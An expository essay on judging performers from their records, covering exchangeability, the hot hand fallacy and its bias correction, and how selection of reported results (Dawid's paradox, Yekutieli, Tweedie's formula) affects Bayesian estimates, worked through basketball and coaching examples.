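Bruno de Finetti proved a converse. If an observer regards a sequence of successes and failures as exchangeable however long it continues, her probabilities must be the same as if someone had drawn a success rate from some distribution and made every attempt independently at that rate. A coach who thinks only that the order of shots is irrelevant has therefore implicitly adopted a prior over quality. The theorem can fail if the sequence must end. Cards dealt from a single deck are exchangeable, but each red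 card makes the next less likely to be red, which can't happen when attempts are independent at a fixed rate, even an unknown one.

De Finetti's theorem also shows how little can be learned from a record about its causes. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five black ones, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. Each red draw actually raises the chance of drawing red again. After five reds the urn contains ten red balls out of 15, so the chance of a sixth is 67%, the same as the estimate for a newcomer with five straight successes under Beta(5, 5). Poirier notes that this kind of urn, called a Pólya urn, corresponds to a beta prior. Every sequence of results has the same probability from the urn as from a shooter whose fixed rate came from that prior, so no one could tell from a record of results, however long, which of the two had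 produced it.

Attempts are not always exchangeable, and free throws taken in pairs can show this. If order were irrelevant, players would miss only the first shot about as often as they missed only the second. The nine Celtics missed only the first in 428 pairs and only the second in 311, a difference far too large to be luck. Eight of the nine did better on their second shot, which Wardrop suggests may be because the first gave them practice. In each of the five NBA seasons that Yaari and Eisenmann studied, the pooled success rate was 4 to 5 percentage points higher on the second shot of a pair. An observer should therefore not compare one player's first shots with another's second shots.

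The blog post *A couple of thoughts regarding the hot hand fallacy fallacy* (2018) objects more broadly to treating quality as fixed. Players improve over months and years with practice and coaching, so there is no obvious reason why their success rates should stay constant over shorter periods. The post accepts that a rate that is constant for a year describes players better than one that swings wildly during a game. A coach can reasonably use the fixed-rate model as an approximation for a newcomer's first few shots.

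### Passing to whoever just scored

If a success is evidence of quality, a team might gain by giving the next shot to whoever just scored, even if scoring doesn't improve that player's chances. Burns (2002), in *Belief in the Hot Hand Improves Performance*, shows that this can happen in a small model. A team has two players, X and Y, who make their shots with probabilities sx and sy. X normally takes a share b of the shots, and Y takes the rest. After a player scores, a number h between 0 and 1 determines how much more likely that player is to get the next shot. X's chance of getting it rises from b to b + h(1 − b) after X scores, and Y's rises from 1 − b to (1 − b) + hb after Y scores.

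The expected number of hits from the first shot is b × sx + (1 − b) × sy, or b(sx − sy) + sy. Without the rule, the second shot would add the same amount.

The rule changes who takes the second shot. With probability b × sx, player X takes the first shot and makes it, and X's chance of getting the second rises by h(1 − b). With probability (1 − b) × sy, player Y scores, and X's chance falls by hb. On average, X's share of second shots therefore changes by

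b × sx × h(1 − b) − (1 − b) × sy × hb = h(b − b²)(sx − sy)

Moving a shot from Y to X adds sx − sy to the expected number of hits, so the gain is this change multiplied by sx − sy. The total for two shots is

expected hits = 2(b(sx − sy) + sy) + h(b − b²)(sx − sy)²

The last term is the benefit of following success. It cannot be negative, because b − b² is never below zero and the difference between the players is squared. On average, the rule gives extra shots to whichever player is better.

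But the gain can be tiny. Suppose X makes 60% of shots and Y makes 40%, with b and h both equal to 0.5. The rule raises X's share of second shots from 50% to 52.5% and expected hits per pair of shots from 1.000 to 1.005, or one extra basket for every 200 pairs. An earlier, longer simulation by Burns also gave a modest benefit, which Raab, Gula and Gigerenzer (2012), in *The Hot Hand Exists in Volleyball and Is Used for Allocation Decisions*, put at about one point in every seven or eight games.

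A coach who knows that X makes 60% and Y makes 40% learns nothing from seeing which of them scored last, and she can simply give X more of the shots. Setting b, the chance that X takes a shot, at 0.525 for both shots would yield 1.010 expected hits, twice the gain from the rule. Giving X every shot would yield 1.200. The rule is more useful when nobody yet knows who is good, as in an informal game among strangers, which Raab and colleagues mention.

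Even a coach who doesn't know which player is better can improve on Burns's rule. Suppose she knows that one player makes 60% of shots and the other 40%, but not which is which. Always giving the second shot to a player who has just scored, and choosing at random after a miss, yields 1.010 expected hits over the two shots. Switching players after a miss instead of choosing at random raises this to 1.020, because a miss is evidence that the other player is better. Over a longer game, she should keep count of each player's successes and attempts, because if quality is fixed, a rule that uses only the latest shot ignores most of what she has seen.

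Burns's model assumes that shots are independent and that each player's success rate stays the same however many shots that player takes. In a real game the defense responds. Burns acknowledges that if a team gave its best shooter every shot, five opponents would soon surround that player. The defense's response also limits the claim that the rule can never do harm. A well-coached team may already divide its shots so that an extra shot by its star would be no more productive than an extra shot by a teammate. In that case sx and sy are effectively equal for the next shot, so the formula gives a gain of zero. If the defense also closes in on whoever has just scored, the team could lose points by following the rule.

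The title of the 2002 paper attributes the improvement to belief in the hot hand, but the equation contains only a rule for passing. Burns distinguishes the belief from the rule in the 2003 paper. Players may be wrong to think that scoring has raised a teammate's chances, but passing to that teammate can still be a good choice. The false belief might even help by supporting the habit of passing this way. Burns (2004), in *Heuristics as beliefs and as behaviors*, reports evidence that it does, more strongly among more skilled players.

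Recent results also become more useful if success rates can change. Burns gives the extreme example of a player whose injury makes scoring impossible. A run of misses begins immediately, but the player's career average barely moves. A coach who relied on that average, which counts every past shot equally, would be slow to notice the change.

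## Does a streak also show a temporary rise in ability?

The previous section treated a shooter's success rate as fixed, so a streak could only be evidence of what that rate was. Believers in the hot hand claim that the rate can rise for a while. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, distinguish two versions of this claim. In one, a player's ability shifts for reasons unrelated to her results, such as finding a rhythm, and the shift produces a run of hits. In the other, success itself makes further success more likely.

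### The 1985 study

Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the claim in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985). They surveyed 100 fans about a hypothetical player who makes half of his shots. Ritzwoller and Romano report in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2021) that the fans, on average, expected him to make 61% of his shots just after a hit and 42% just after a miss.

The researchers looked for such a gap in three sets of data. In 48 home games of the Philadelphia 76ers, a professional team, players shot worse after consecutive hits. But players in a game choose their shots, and defenders can pay more attention to someone who has just scored. Free throws avoid both problems. In the records of the nine Boston Celtics that Wardrop later reanalyzed, the researchers found no sign that making the first free throw helped with the second.

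Their main test was a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams. Most took 100 shots each, changing position after every shot, from a distance at which the researchers expected them to make about half. After three or more hits in a row, the players on average made 49% of their next shots, compared with 45% after three or more misses. Luck could easily produce a difference that small. The shooters and observers also bet on each shot beforehand, and the researchers concluded that neither group could predict the results.

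Gilovich and colleagues concluded that basketball shooting resembles coin tossing and that belief in the hot hand is a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Most academics accepted this for the next three decades.

### Why the average comes out too low

The Cornell test assumed that a player with a constant 50% success rate would, on average, do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that this assumption is false given how the researchers calculated their averages. Three flips of a fair coin show the problem. For each of the eight equally likely sequences, the table gives the number of flips that come immediately after a head and the proportion of those flips that are heads.

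| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two sequences have no flip to count. The average proportion over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

This is about 42%, although the coin is fair and its flips are independent.

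Eight of the individual flips follow a head, and four of those eight are heads, exactly half. The shortfall comes from giving each sequence the same weight. HHH supplies two of the four heads but counts as one sequence, and each of the three sequences with a proportion of 0 counts just as much, though it has only one flip that follows a head. Someone who bets on heads after every head will still win half the bets in the long run.

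Suppose someone picks at random one of the flips that follow a streak of heads in a longer sequence. If a flip in that position is a head, the next flip also follows a streak and can be picked too. A tail ends the streak, so it tends to be among fewer flips to pick from and has a better chance of being picked. *The hot hand in the wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2022) illustrates another part of the effect with a player who makes exactly 10 of 20 shots. Once someone has picked one of the makes, only 9 of the other 19 shots are makes, so the chance that the next shot is a make is 9/19, or 47%.

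The bias is larger for longer streaks and usually smaller for longer sequences. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the expected proportion of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%. The Cornell test compared success after three hits, which is biased downward, with success after three misses, which is biased upward. For a shooter with a constant 50% chance of making each shot, the expected difference is −8 percentage points with 100 shots and −20 points with 40.

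Calculating each player's rates separately introduces this downward bias. Researchers could avoid it by pooling everyone's shots, but differences in quality between players would then inflate the result, as they did for Bird and Robey.

### The corrected results

Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the bias for each player in the Cornell data from his or her overall success rate and number of shots. Correcting for it raised the average difference between shooting percentage after three hits and after three misses from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. This average covers 25 players, because the 26th had no shots after three straight hits. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in the 2015–16 season was 12 points above the median.

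They checked the result with a permutation test, which compares a player's actual sequence with random reorderings of the same hits and misses. If the player's success rate is constant, every order is equally likely, and the bias affects the reordered sequences as much as the real one. The hot hand was also statistically significant in this test. With all the shots pooled, the difference was 17 points, or about 14 after adjusting for differences between players and for the bias.

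Similar corrections changed the results of other experiments. In a 2013 study with Olympic players, the difference had been −2 points.

| Experiment | Shots per player | Corrected difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players, 2013 | 40 | 18 |
| Cornell, 1985 | Mostly 100 | 13 |
| NBA three-point contests over 28 years | At least 100 | 8 |
| Six players, 1979 | 540 | 7 |
| Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment, eight players | Over 900 | 4 |

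All the estimates are positive, which is evidence against the coin-tossing model. But the differences were smallest in the experiments that measured each player most thoroughly, so the typical effect may be closer to 4 points than to 13.

### Why a hit is a weak sign of a hot state

Even a correct comparison of shots after hits and after misses can understate the hot hand. A player can make three shots in a row without being hot, and a hot player can miss. The shots after a streak and the shots after a run of misses therefore both include some hot and some normal shooting. This mixing makes the measured difference smaller than the true difference between hot and normal shooting, an effect statisticians call attenuation.

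A simple model shows how large it can be. Suppose a player makes 50% of her shots in her normal state and 70% when she is hot. She is hot for 10% of her shots, so her long-run success rate is 52%. After each shot in the hot state, she has a 90% chance of staying hot, so a hot spell lasts 10 shots on average. To keep the share of hot shots at 10%, her chance of becoming hot after a normal shot must be 1 in 90.

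A coach who knows all this, but cannot see which state she is in, starts with a 10% probability that she is hot. She makes a shot. The likelihood ratio for hot against normal is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.4 to 9, a probability of 13.5%. Before predicting the next shot, the coach must also allow for a change of state:

0.135 × 0.9 + 0.865 × 1/90 = 0.131

The chance that she is hot for the next shot is 13.1%, and the chance that she makes it is 52.6%. Repeating the two steps gives the rest of the table.

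| Latest results | Probability that she is hot for the next shot | Chance that she makes it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| One hit | 13.1% | 52.6% |
| Two hits | 16.6% | 53.3% |
| Three hits | 20.5% | 54.1% |
| Five hits | 29.0% | 55.8% |
| Three misses | 3.7% | 50.7% |

Being hot raises this player's chance by 20 percentage points. Yet even with unlimited data, a researcher would find that her hit rate is only 3.4 points higher after three hits than after three misses, and 1.3 points higher after one hit than after one miss. For this reason, Miller and Sanjurjo call their estimates conservative.

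The same argument makes the Cornell figure of 13 points hard to accept at face value. To produce a gap that wide, the player in this model would have to make about 90% of her shots when hot. If hot spells were longer and more frequent, she could make fewer, but the figure would still be close to 80% at the far end of the range that Miller and Sanjurjo consider plausible, where players are hot for 20% of shots and 98% likely to stay hot. Few people would expect that of an average college player who normally makes half her shots. If making shots itself improves a player's chances on the next one, a 13-point gap doesn't require such an extreme hot state, because the streak helps cause the rise as well as being a sign of it. Luck may also have inflated the estimate. The range within two standard errors of it runs from about 4 to 22 points, and the lower end is close to what the model predicts.

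People at the court can see a player's technique and apparent confidence, so they may know more than the sequence of hits and misses shows. In Miller and Sanjurjo's reanalysis of the bets from the Cornell experiment, players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher on shots that bettors had expected them to make. Some of that difference could have come from bettors knowing which positions suited a shooter. In another experiment, semi-professional players who had not watched the shooting ranked their teammates by how much they thought each one improved after three straight hits. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the measured improvements.

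### How much the experiments can establish

Ritzwoller and Romano agree that the 1985 calculation was biased, but they think the corrected data support only a narrow conclusion. When they allowed for the number of players tested, only one player in the Cornell experiment, a man labeled Shooter 109, had a record that consistently differed from a random sequence. He missed his first nine shots. Soon afterward he made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Only about 1 in 10,000 random reorderings of his shots showed as much clustering, which is strong evidence that not every player's hits and misses come in random order.

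The rest of the evidence depends heavily on Shooter 109. Ritzwoller and Romano ran eight tests on the whole group, using streaks of one to four shots and two ways of measuring the effect. Four were significant at the 5% level with him included and only one without him. But the one that stayed significant compared shots after three hits with shots after three misses, which is the comparison Miller and Sanjurjo emphasize. Leaving him out lowers the average corrected difference only from 13 points to 11, by Miller and Sanjurjo's figures for individual players. So removing him weakens the case that the effect is real more than it changes the estimate of its size.

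Ritzwoller and Romano also asked whether the experiments were large enough to detect a believable hot hand. In one scenario, half of all players are streaky, and their chance of success rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits and falls by 3.8 points after three misses. That is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of NBA players' shooting percentages, and they consider this scenario generous to the hot hand. Averaged over all players, the success rate is 3.8 points higher after three hits than after three misses, close to the 3.4 points in the two-state model.

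Ritzwoller and Romano examined four shooting experiments, none of which had a good chance of detecting an effect of this kind. By their approximation, the Cornell experiment, with 2,515 shots, had about a one in four chance, and an 80% chance would have required about 17,000 shots. Their result means that the original failure to find a hot hand was weak evidence that there is none, and that the corrected estimates are too imprecise to establish that the effect is large.

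### Streaks in real games

Professional games provide far more shots, but the shots differ in difficulty. A player who feels hot may take harder shots, and the defense may respond. Pelechrinis and Winston tried to correct for this using about 400,000 shots from the 2013–14 and 2014–15 NBA seasons. They trained a neural network to estimate the chance of making each shot from details such as the distance to the basket, the position of the nearest defender and who was shooting. They then compared each player's success after one to four made shots in a row with the model's predictions for those shots.

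| Straight hits | Players with a hot hand, out of 153 | Their average gain in percentage points | Average change for all 153 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 30 | +2.7 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 29 | +4.4 | −2.7 |
| 4 | 41 | +5.8 | −2.2 |

If nobody had a hot hand, about eight of the 153 players would pass a test at the 5% level by luck, so Pelechrinis and Winston conclude that most of the players who passed are streaky. The size of their gains is less certain. Players are in the second column because their records showed large gains, so luck is more likely to have favored them. The figures for four straight hits also rest on an average of only 33 shots per player. Kemba Walker, the example in the paper, made 51.6% of his 62 shots after three straight hits, and his adjusted gain was 11.3 points. With so few shots, the standard deviation from luck alone is about 6 points.

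The average player did worse than expected after hits. Pelechrinis and Winston attribute this to regression to the mean, but regression would only return players to their expected rate. More likely, shots after a streak are harder in ways the model doesn't account for. Studies conflict on whether adjusting for difficulty removes the drop. Pelechrinis and Winston cite a study by Lantis and Nesson that still found a lower success rate after a streak of field goals, but Miller and Sanjurjo cite two earlier studies in which the drop disappeared after partial adjustments for defense and shot location. Game data can also make a player's ability seem to rise when it hasn't. For example, a player who finds a weak defender to shoot over may score several times in a row.

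Free throws are more uniform. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026), a survey of research in two journals, reports a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes that used a full NBA season and allowed for differences between shooters. Arkes found that making the first free throw raised the chance of making the second by 2 to 3 percentage points. The fans in the 1985 survey expected a hypothetical 70% free-throw shooter to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a gap of 8 points. Attenuation does not explain their overestimate, because they were predicting the next shot after a single hit or miss, which is what Arkes measured. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that the survey's wording may have encouraged fans to expect a difference. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a blog post written after Miller and Sanjurjo's criticism became known, still describes the 1985 study as convincing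 evidence that fans greatly exaggerate the effect.

### Updating when ability can change

A coach can estimate a fixed success rate from the number of hits and attempts alone, but if the rate can change, the order of the shots matters too. Suppose the player in the two-state model takes ten shots and makes five. If the five hits came first, she has a 4% chance of being hot for the next shot and a 50.8% chance of making it. If the five misses came first, those chances are 16% and 53.1%.

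Old results become less informative because the player may have changed state since. In this model, what the coach knows about her current state loses about 11% of its value with each further shot, or half after six. Even if the coach were certain that she was hot now, the probability that she would be hot 20 shots later would be only 19%, compared with 10% for a player the coach knew nothing about.

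How long recent form remains useful for prediction depends on how long hot and cold states last, which researchers can estimate from data. Calvo, Armero and Spezia (2023), in *A Bayesian hidden Markov model for assessing the hot hand phenomenon*, fitted a model with a hot and a cold state to 11,042 shots by one NBA team, the Miami Heat, in the 2005–06 season. Right beside the basket, the team almost never missed when hot but made about 46% of its shots when cold. Yet knowing the team's current state for certain would barely have helped predict the next one, because the team had a 41% chance of being hot for its next shot if it was hot now and a 38% chance if it was cold. Because the model represents the team as a single shooter, it may not detect longer hot or cold spells in individual players.

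Ability can also drift gradually instead of jumping between two states. In that case, a coach can update by moving the old estimate a fixed fraction g of the way toward each new result. After a long record, the best fraction is the one at which each result removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. If both luck and drift follow the normal distribution, it satisfies

g² / (1 − g) = (variance of the drift between results) / (variance of luck in one result)

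Suppose luck in a golfer's score has a standard deviation of 3 strokes per round, and her ability drifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 strokes between rounds, or about 1 stroke over 100 rounds. Then g is about 3.3%. The latest round gets that weight, and a round played 21 rounds earlier gets half as much. If her ability were fixed, the estimate would keep improving as the record grew, but with this drift it never becomes more precise than an average of about 30 rounds would be without drift. Older rounds still count this much because each round contains so much luck that a coach who looked only at the last five would mostly be following noise.

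A coach watching a newcomer has to consider both lasting quality and current form. In the two-state model, where the coach already knows the player's long-run rate, five straight hits raise her chance of making the next shot by about 4 percentage points. For a newcomer with a fixed rate, the same streak raised the estimate by 17 points at the club where newcomers differ widely and by 2 at the club where they are nearly alike. At the first club, a streak is mainly evidence that a newcomer is good. At the second, if players have hot spells like those in the model, it could be stronger evidence of her form that afternoon than of her lasting quality.

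## Does it matter how the results came to the observer's attention?

A coach who watches a newcomer make her first five shots has evidence that she is good rather than ordinary, with a likelihood ratio of about 10.5. Suppose instead that a friend watches her take fifty shots and tells the coach only that she made five in a row at some point. This is much weaker evidence, because an ordinary shooter will probably make five in a row somewhere in fifty shots.

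### Five in a row out of fifty

A likelihood ratio has to compare the probabilities of what the coach actually learned, which is that a run of at least five occurred within fifty shots. Let R(n) be the probability that a shooter with success rate p completes such a run within n shots. Her first run of five ends exactly on shot n if she makes the last five shots, misses the one before them, and has no run of five before that miss. For n of 6 or more, this gives

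R(n) = R(n − 1) + (1 − R(n − 6)) × (1 − p) × p⁵

starting from R(5) = p⁵, with R equal to zero for fewer than five shots. The table applies the formula to the 50% and 80% shooters. The last column assumes that one newcomer in ten is good.

| Shots the friend watched | Chance of a run of five, ordinary shooter | Chance of a run of five, good shooter | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is good |
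|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 10.5 | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 66% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 92% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 50 | 55% | 99.9% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 100 | 81% | Almost 100% | 1.2 | 12% |

In fifty shots, a good shooter is almost certain to make five in a row at some point, and an ordinary one has a 55% chance of doing so. The friend's report of such a streak is therefore only weak evidence that she is good. A report that she never made five in a row would be much stronger evidence, shifting the odds by about 450 to 1 toward her being ordinary.

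The difficulty disappears if the friend reports all fifty results. The likelihood ratio for s successes in fifty attempts is 1.6ˢ × 0.4⁵⁰⁻ˢ, whatever their order. If she made 40 of the fifty, the record favors "good" by about 15,000 to 1. If she made 25, it favors "ordinary" by about 70,000 to 1, even if five of those 25 came in a row. The coach doesn't need to correct for the friend's interest in streaks, because he can see everything she saw.

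The friend's habit of mentioning only streaks is a selection rule, a process that determines which performers or results an observer sees. An observer who knows the rule can allow for it, and the selected result may then be surprisingly useful. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared an observer who sees a random result with one who sees the best of several and knows how many there were. Selection makes good results more common but weaker as evidence. Whether the observer learns more from the best result or from a random one depends on how luck is distributed.

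A fund manager might show investors only the best of ten years. If luck in each year follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best year will on average be 15.4 points above the manager's true advantage, and an investor who takes it at face value will be badly misled. An investor who knows there were ten years can subtract the 15.4 points and get a better measurement than one year chosen at random would give. This is because the top results of a normal distribution lie close together, so luck in the best year has a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. If luck instead followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the best year would be a worse measurement than a random one, because the upper tail thins out more slowly and the standard deviation of the best year would be 12.4 points. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty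 about how many results the best one was chosen from tends to hurt the observer.

### The best of ten performers

Suppose instead that ten newcomers take five shots each, and the friend tells the coach about the one with the best record, who made all five. It seems the coach should discount this too, because even if all ten were ordinary, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would make all five.

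The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that Bayes' rule doesn't require lowering the estimate because someone picked the newcomer for her results. The posterior probability already takes account of those results, so learning that they were the reason for picking her doesn't change it. If the coach knows that one newcomer in ten is good, the probability that this one is good is 54%, the same as if he had chosen her before anyone took a shot.

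We can see why by counting the shooters in 1,000 groups of ten, which contain 1,000 good shooters and 9,000 ordinary ones. About 328 of the good shooters and 281 of the ordinary ones make all five shots, so 54% of perfect records belong to good shooters. The friend looks only at results, and so can't favor the lucky ordinary shooters over the good ones. If two newcomers in a group have perfect records, the friend can only pick between them at random.

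Statisticians call this Dawid's selection paradox because it conflicts with the usual advice to correct for selection. Senn illustrated it in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* with a simulation of drug compounds, which works equally well for performers. True quality had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and luck had a variance of 4, so the shrinkage rule gives a single score a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one of ten performers at random, and in another 500 he picked the highest scorer. With each extra point of score, true quality rose by an average of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners.

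The winners' raw scores still overstate their quality. The best of ten performers in this population scores about 3.4 on average, but that performer's true quality averages only 0.7. Ordinary shrinkage already fully corrects for this, since 0.2 × 3.4 is about 0.7. An observer who deducted more because the performer was the best of ten would be correcting for the same exaggeration twice.

The other nine results are irrelevant because a complete prior already contains a great deal of information, as Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. Senn drew samples of true values from a normal distribution and found that even 1,000 of them gave only a fair picture of its shape. An observer who states the mean, variance and shape of the prior is claiming to know as much as if he had measured thousands of performers almost perfectly. Nine more short records would add very little to that.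 If he were unsure of the base rate, the other nine would help him estimate it, whichever of the ten he was judging.

Senn contrasts this with a case in which the discount is necessary. A laboratory takes 200 measurements of one treatment, splits them at random into ten batches of 20, and reports the batch with the highest average. In the basketball equivalent, one newcomer takes ten sets of five shots, and the friend reports her best set, a perfect five. An ordinary shooter has at least one perfect set 27% of the time, and a good shooter does 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3.6, and the probability that she is good is 29%. The coach hears about the best of ten sets in both versions, but when the sets came from ten different people, he should have put the probability at 54%.

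### Whose results are missing?

Yekutieli (2008) turned this contrast into a general rule in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*. Let π(q) be the prior probability of quality q, f(x | q) the probability that a performer of that quality produces results x, and S(q) the probability that such a performer's results pass whatever test the observer or informant applies.

In the first case, someone draws a performer and her results together. If the results fail the test, both are discarded and a new performer takes her place. Better performers pass more often, so the distribution of quality among those who pass is proportional to π(q) × S(q). Among performers of quality q who pass, the probability of the results x is f(x | q)/S(q). Multiplying the two cancels S(q) and leaves the ordinary posterior:

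posterior ∝ π(q) × f(x | q)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Yekutieli calls quality "random" in this case.

In the second case, someone draws a performer once and then keeps drawing new results for her until a set passes. Every performer passes eventually, so passing doesn't change the distribution of quality, and nothing cancels:

posterior ∝ π(q) × f(x | q) / S(q)

Yekutieli calls quality "fixed" here. The names are easy to confuse, so it may help to think about whose results are missing. An observer who knows the base rate can ignore missing results from other performers, but not from the performer he is judging.

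The division can change the conclusion completely. Suppose a newcomer films herself taking sets of five shots and sends the coach the first set in which she makes at least four. An ordinary shooter makes at least four in 19% of sets, and a good one does so in 74%.

| Set in the video | Likelihood ratio if it was her only set | Likelihood ratio if she filmed until a set passed |
|---|---|---|
| Five out of five | 10.5 | 2.7 |
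| Four out of five | 2.6 | 0.67 |

A video of four successes out of five should slightly lower the coach's opinion of her, because a good shooter who waited for a set worth sending would more often have sent a perfect one. If she sent only perfect sets, the video would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and he would learn nothing from it. Yekutieli notes that, more generally, when only the observed outcome could have been selected, the adjusted likelihood is the same for every level of quality.

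Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, adapt one of Yekutieli's examples to show that either formula can be correct for the same data, depending on what is being estimated. Students at a school sit an exam, and a university admits those who score above a threshold. The university sees only the admitted students' scores. The ordinary posterior is correct for estimating one admitted student's ability, because the missing scores belong to other people. To estimate the average ability of students at the school, the university has to divide by the chance of passing, because the missing scores are part of the school's own record.

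Suppose the threshold is 0, the prior for quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and scores vary around quality with a variance of 1. Yekutieli tells a slightly different story but uses the same two formulas, and calculated that a score of 1 gives an estimate of 0.5 without the division and 0.10 with it. The second estimate is so much lower because even a weak school has some students who score above 0, and the university never sees the rest. If the university also knew how many of the school's students had failed, it could include them in the likelihood and would no longer need to divide.

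### A disagreement about the two cases

Yekutieli argues that Dawid's reasoning covers only the first case, and that Senn's drug compounds belong in the second because each has a fixed true effect. He recalculated an example with two compounds that scored 0 and 2. The ordinary estimate for the better one is 0.4, and his adjusted estimate is 0.16.

The right figure depends on what would have happened if the results had come out differently. The adjusted figure applies when a laboratory keeps retesting the same two compounds until the second beats the first, then reports only that round. If the laboratory instead tests each compound once and reports whichever does better, it has hidden no earlier rounds, so 0.4 is correct as long as the prior is. A fixed true effect isn't enough to put a compound in this second case, because a newcomer's quality was also fixed before she took her first shot.

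An observer often can't tell which process produced the result. Rasines and Young recommend using the adjusted posterior to avoid any possible bias. This is cautious, but it can make the estimate too low. If the coach applied it to the best of ten newcomers and treated a perfect record as the only one that could pass, his estimate for her would stay at 10% when the correct figure is 54%.

Part of their case for adjustment is that the ordinary posterior is accurate only on average over the performers who pass. They simulated performers whose quality had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, added luck with a variance of 0.2, and counted only those with positive scores as passing. Among those who passed, ranges meant to contain the true quality 90% of the time did so overall, but less often for weak performers. For example, a performer with a true quality of −0.5 passes 13% of the time, and when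 she does, the range contains −0.5 only about 57% of the time.

*Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (Hoff and Tokdar, 2025) gives the example of a county that uses test scores from samples of students to identify an underperforming school. The county superintendent may be satisfied with a method that gives a range containing the chosen school's true average 90% of the time, counted over all the schools it might pick. The staff of one school have good reason to want to know how often the range is right when the method picks their school. Hoff and Tokdar proved that, if luck is normally distributed, any method that guarantees such a rate for each group when it scores highest, whatever the true averages are, produces ranges with infinite expected width. By symmetry, the same holds for the lowest-scoring group. A useful range therefore needs either a weaker guarantee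 or some assumption about how much schools differ.

### Why a wrong prior does more damage after selection

Dawid's result assumes the prior is right. In Senn's simulated population, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the correct weight on a score is 0.2. An observer who thought the standard deviation was 2 would use a weight of 0.5. For performers picked at random, his estimates would still be right on average, since he would overrate the high scorers and underrate the low scorers equally. But the best of ten is hardly ever a low scorer, so his errors would not balance, and he would estimate 1.7 on average when true quality averages 0.7.

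In a simulation, Yekutieli generated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, measured each once with luck of standard deviation 1, and selected the 932 measurements furthest from zero. With the correct prior, 95% ranges contained 95.3% of the selected true values. He then tried a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely and so does no shrinking. Its ranges contained 95.1% of all 100,000 true values, so checking the whole population would not have revealed a problem, but they contained only 65.4% of the selected ones.

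Rasines and Young point out that a flat or very wide prior amounts to a strong assumption after selection, even though people often choose one in order to assume as little as possible. Such a prior puts most of its probability on performers so good or so bad that luck hardly affects whether they pass, so an observer who uses it is in effect assuming that anyone who passed deserved to. In a comment prompted by Senn's article, Dawid said that selection can make the conclusion "enormously" more sensitive to the choice of prior, and that choosing one uncritically may lead to conclusions no one should believe.

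### Correcting the highest scores

With many performers, an observer can correct the top scores without specifying a prior at all. The method uses Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956 and Efron examined in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If luck is normal with variance σ² and f(x) is the density of scores among all performers, the average true quality of those who score x is

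estimate = x + σ² × (slope of log f at x)

To derive it, note that the scores of performers with quality q form a normal curve centered on q. The slope of that curve at x is its height multiplied by (q − x)/σ². Averaging over all performers gives

slope of f at x = f(x) × (average quality of those who score x − x) / σ²

Dividing both sides by f(x) turns the left side into the slope of log f, and rearranging gives the formula.

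Near the top of the range, higher scores are rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula moves the estimate down. In Senn's population, scores have a variance of 5, the slope of log f is −x/5, and the estimate is x − 4x/5, or 0.2x, as before. The correction takes a different form when quality is distributed differently. García Rasines's *Selective Inference* gives an example from Efron in which luck has a variance of 1 and quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most performers are near zero and a few are far above it. The formula then subtracts almost exactly 1 from every high score, so a 5 becomes 4 and a 7 becomes 6. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would cut them to 3 and 4.

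The formula contains only the density of scores, which the observer can estimate from the scores themselves, as in other empirical Bayes methods. Geneticists use it when they search hundreds of thousands of points in the genome for links to a disease and report the strongest. They have good reason to expect these links to be exaggerated. In a 2003 analysis that Yekutieli cites, the first positive study gave a larger effect than the later studies combined for 24 of 25 reported links. The method, described in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, starts by sorting the scores into bins of equal width and ends with a smooth estimate of log f, whose slope gives the correction. A coach with ten newcomers could not use it, because ten scores are too few to estimate the slope. Even with thousands of scores, the slope is least certain at the top, where scores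 are scarce.

García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, find Efron's evidence that the formula protects against selection bias convincing, but warn that this protection holds only in Yekutieli's first case, where selection acts on performers and results together. If each performer had already hidden her own bad results, the distribution of visible scores would not reveal it, and the formula would make the wrong correction.

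### When the observer starts and stops watching

An observer also selects results by choosing when to watch. Suppose a coach arrives at the gym at five o'clock, as he does every day, and sees a newcomer make five straight shots. The likelihood ratio is 10.5, even if her streak began before he walked in, because his arrival had nothing to do with her shooting.

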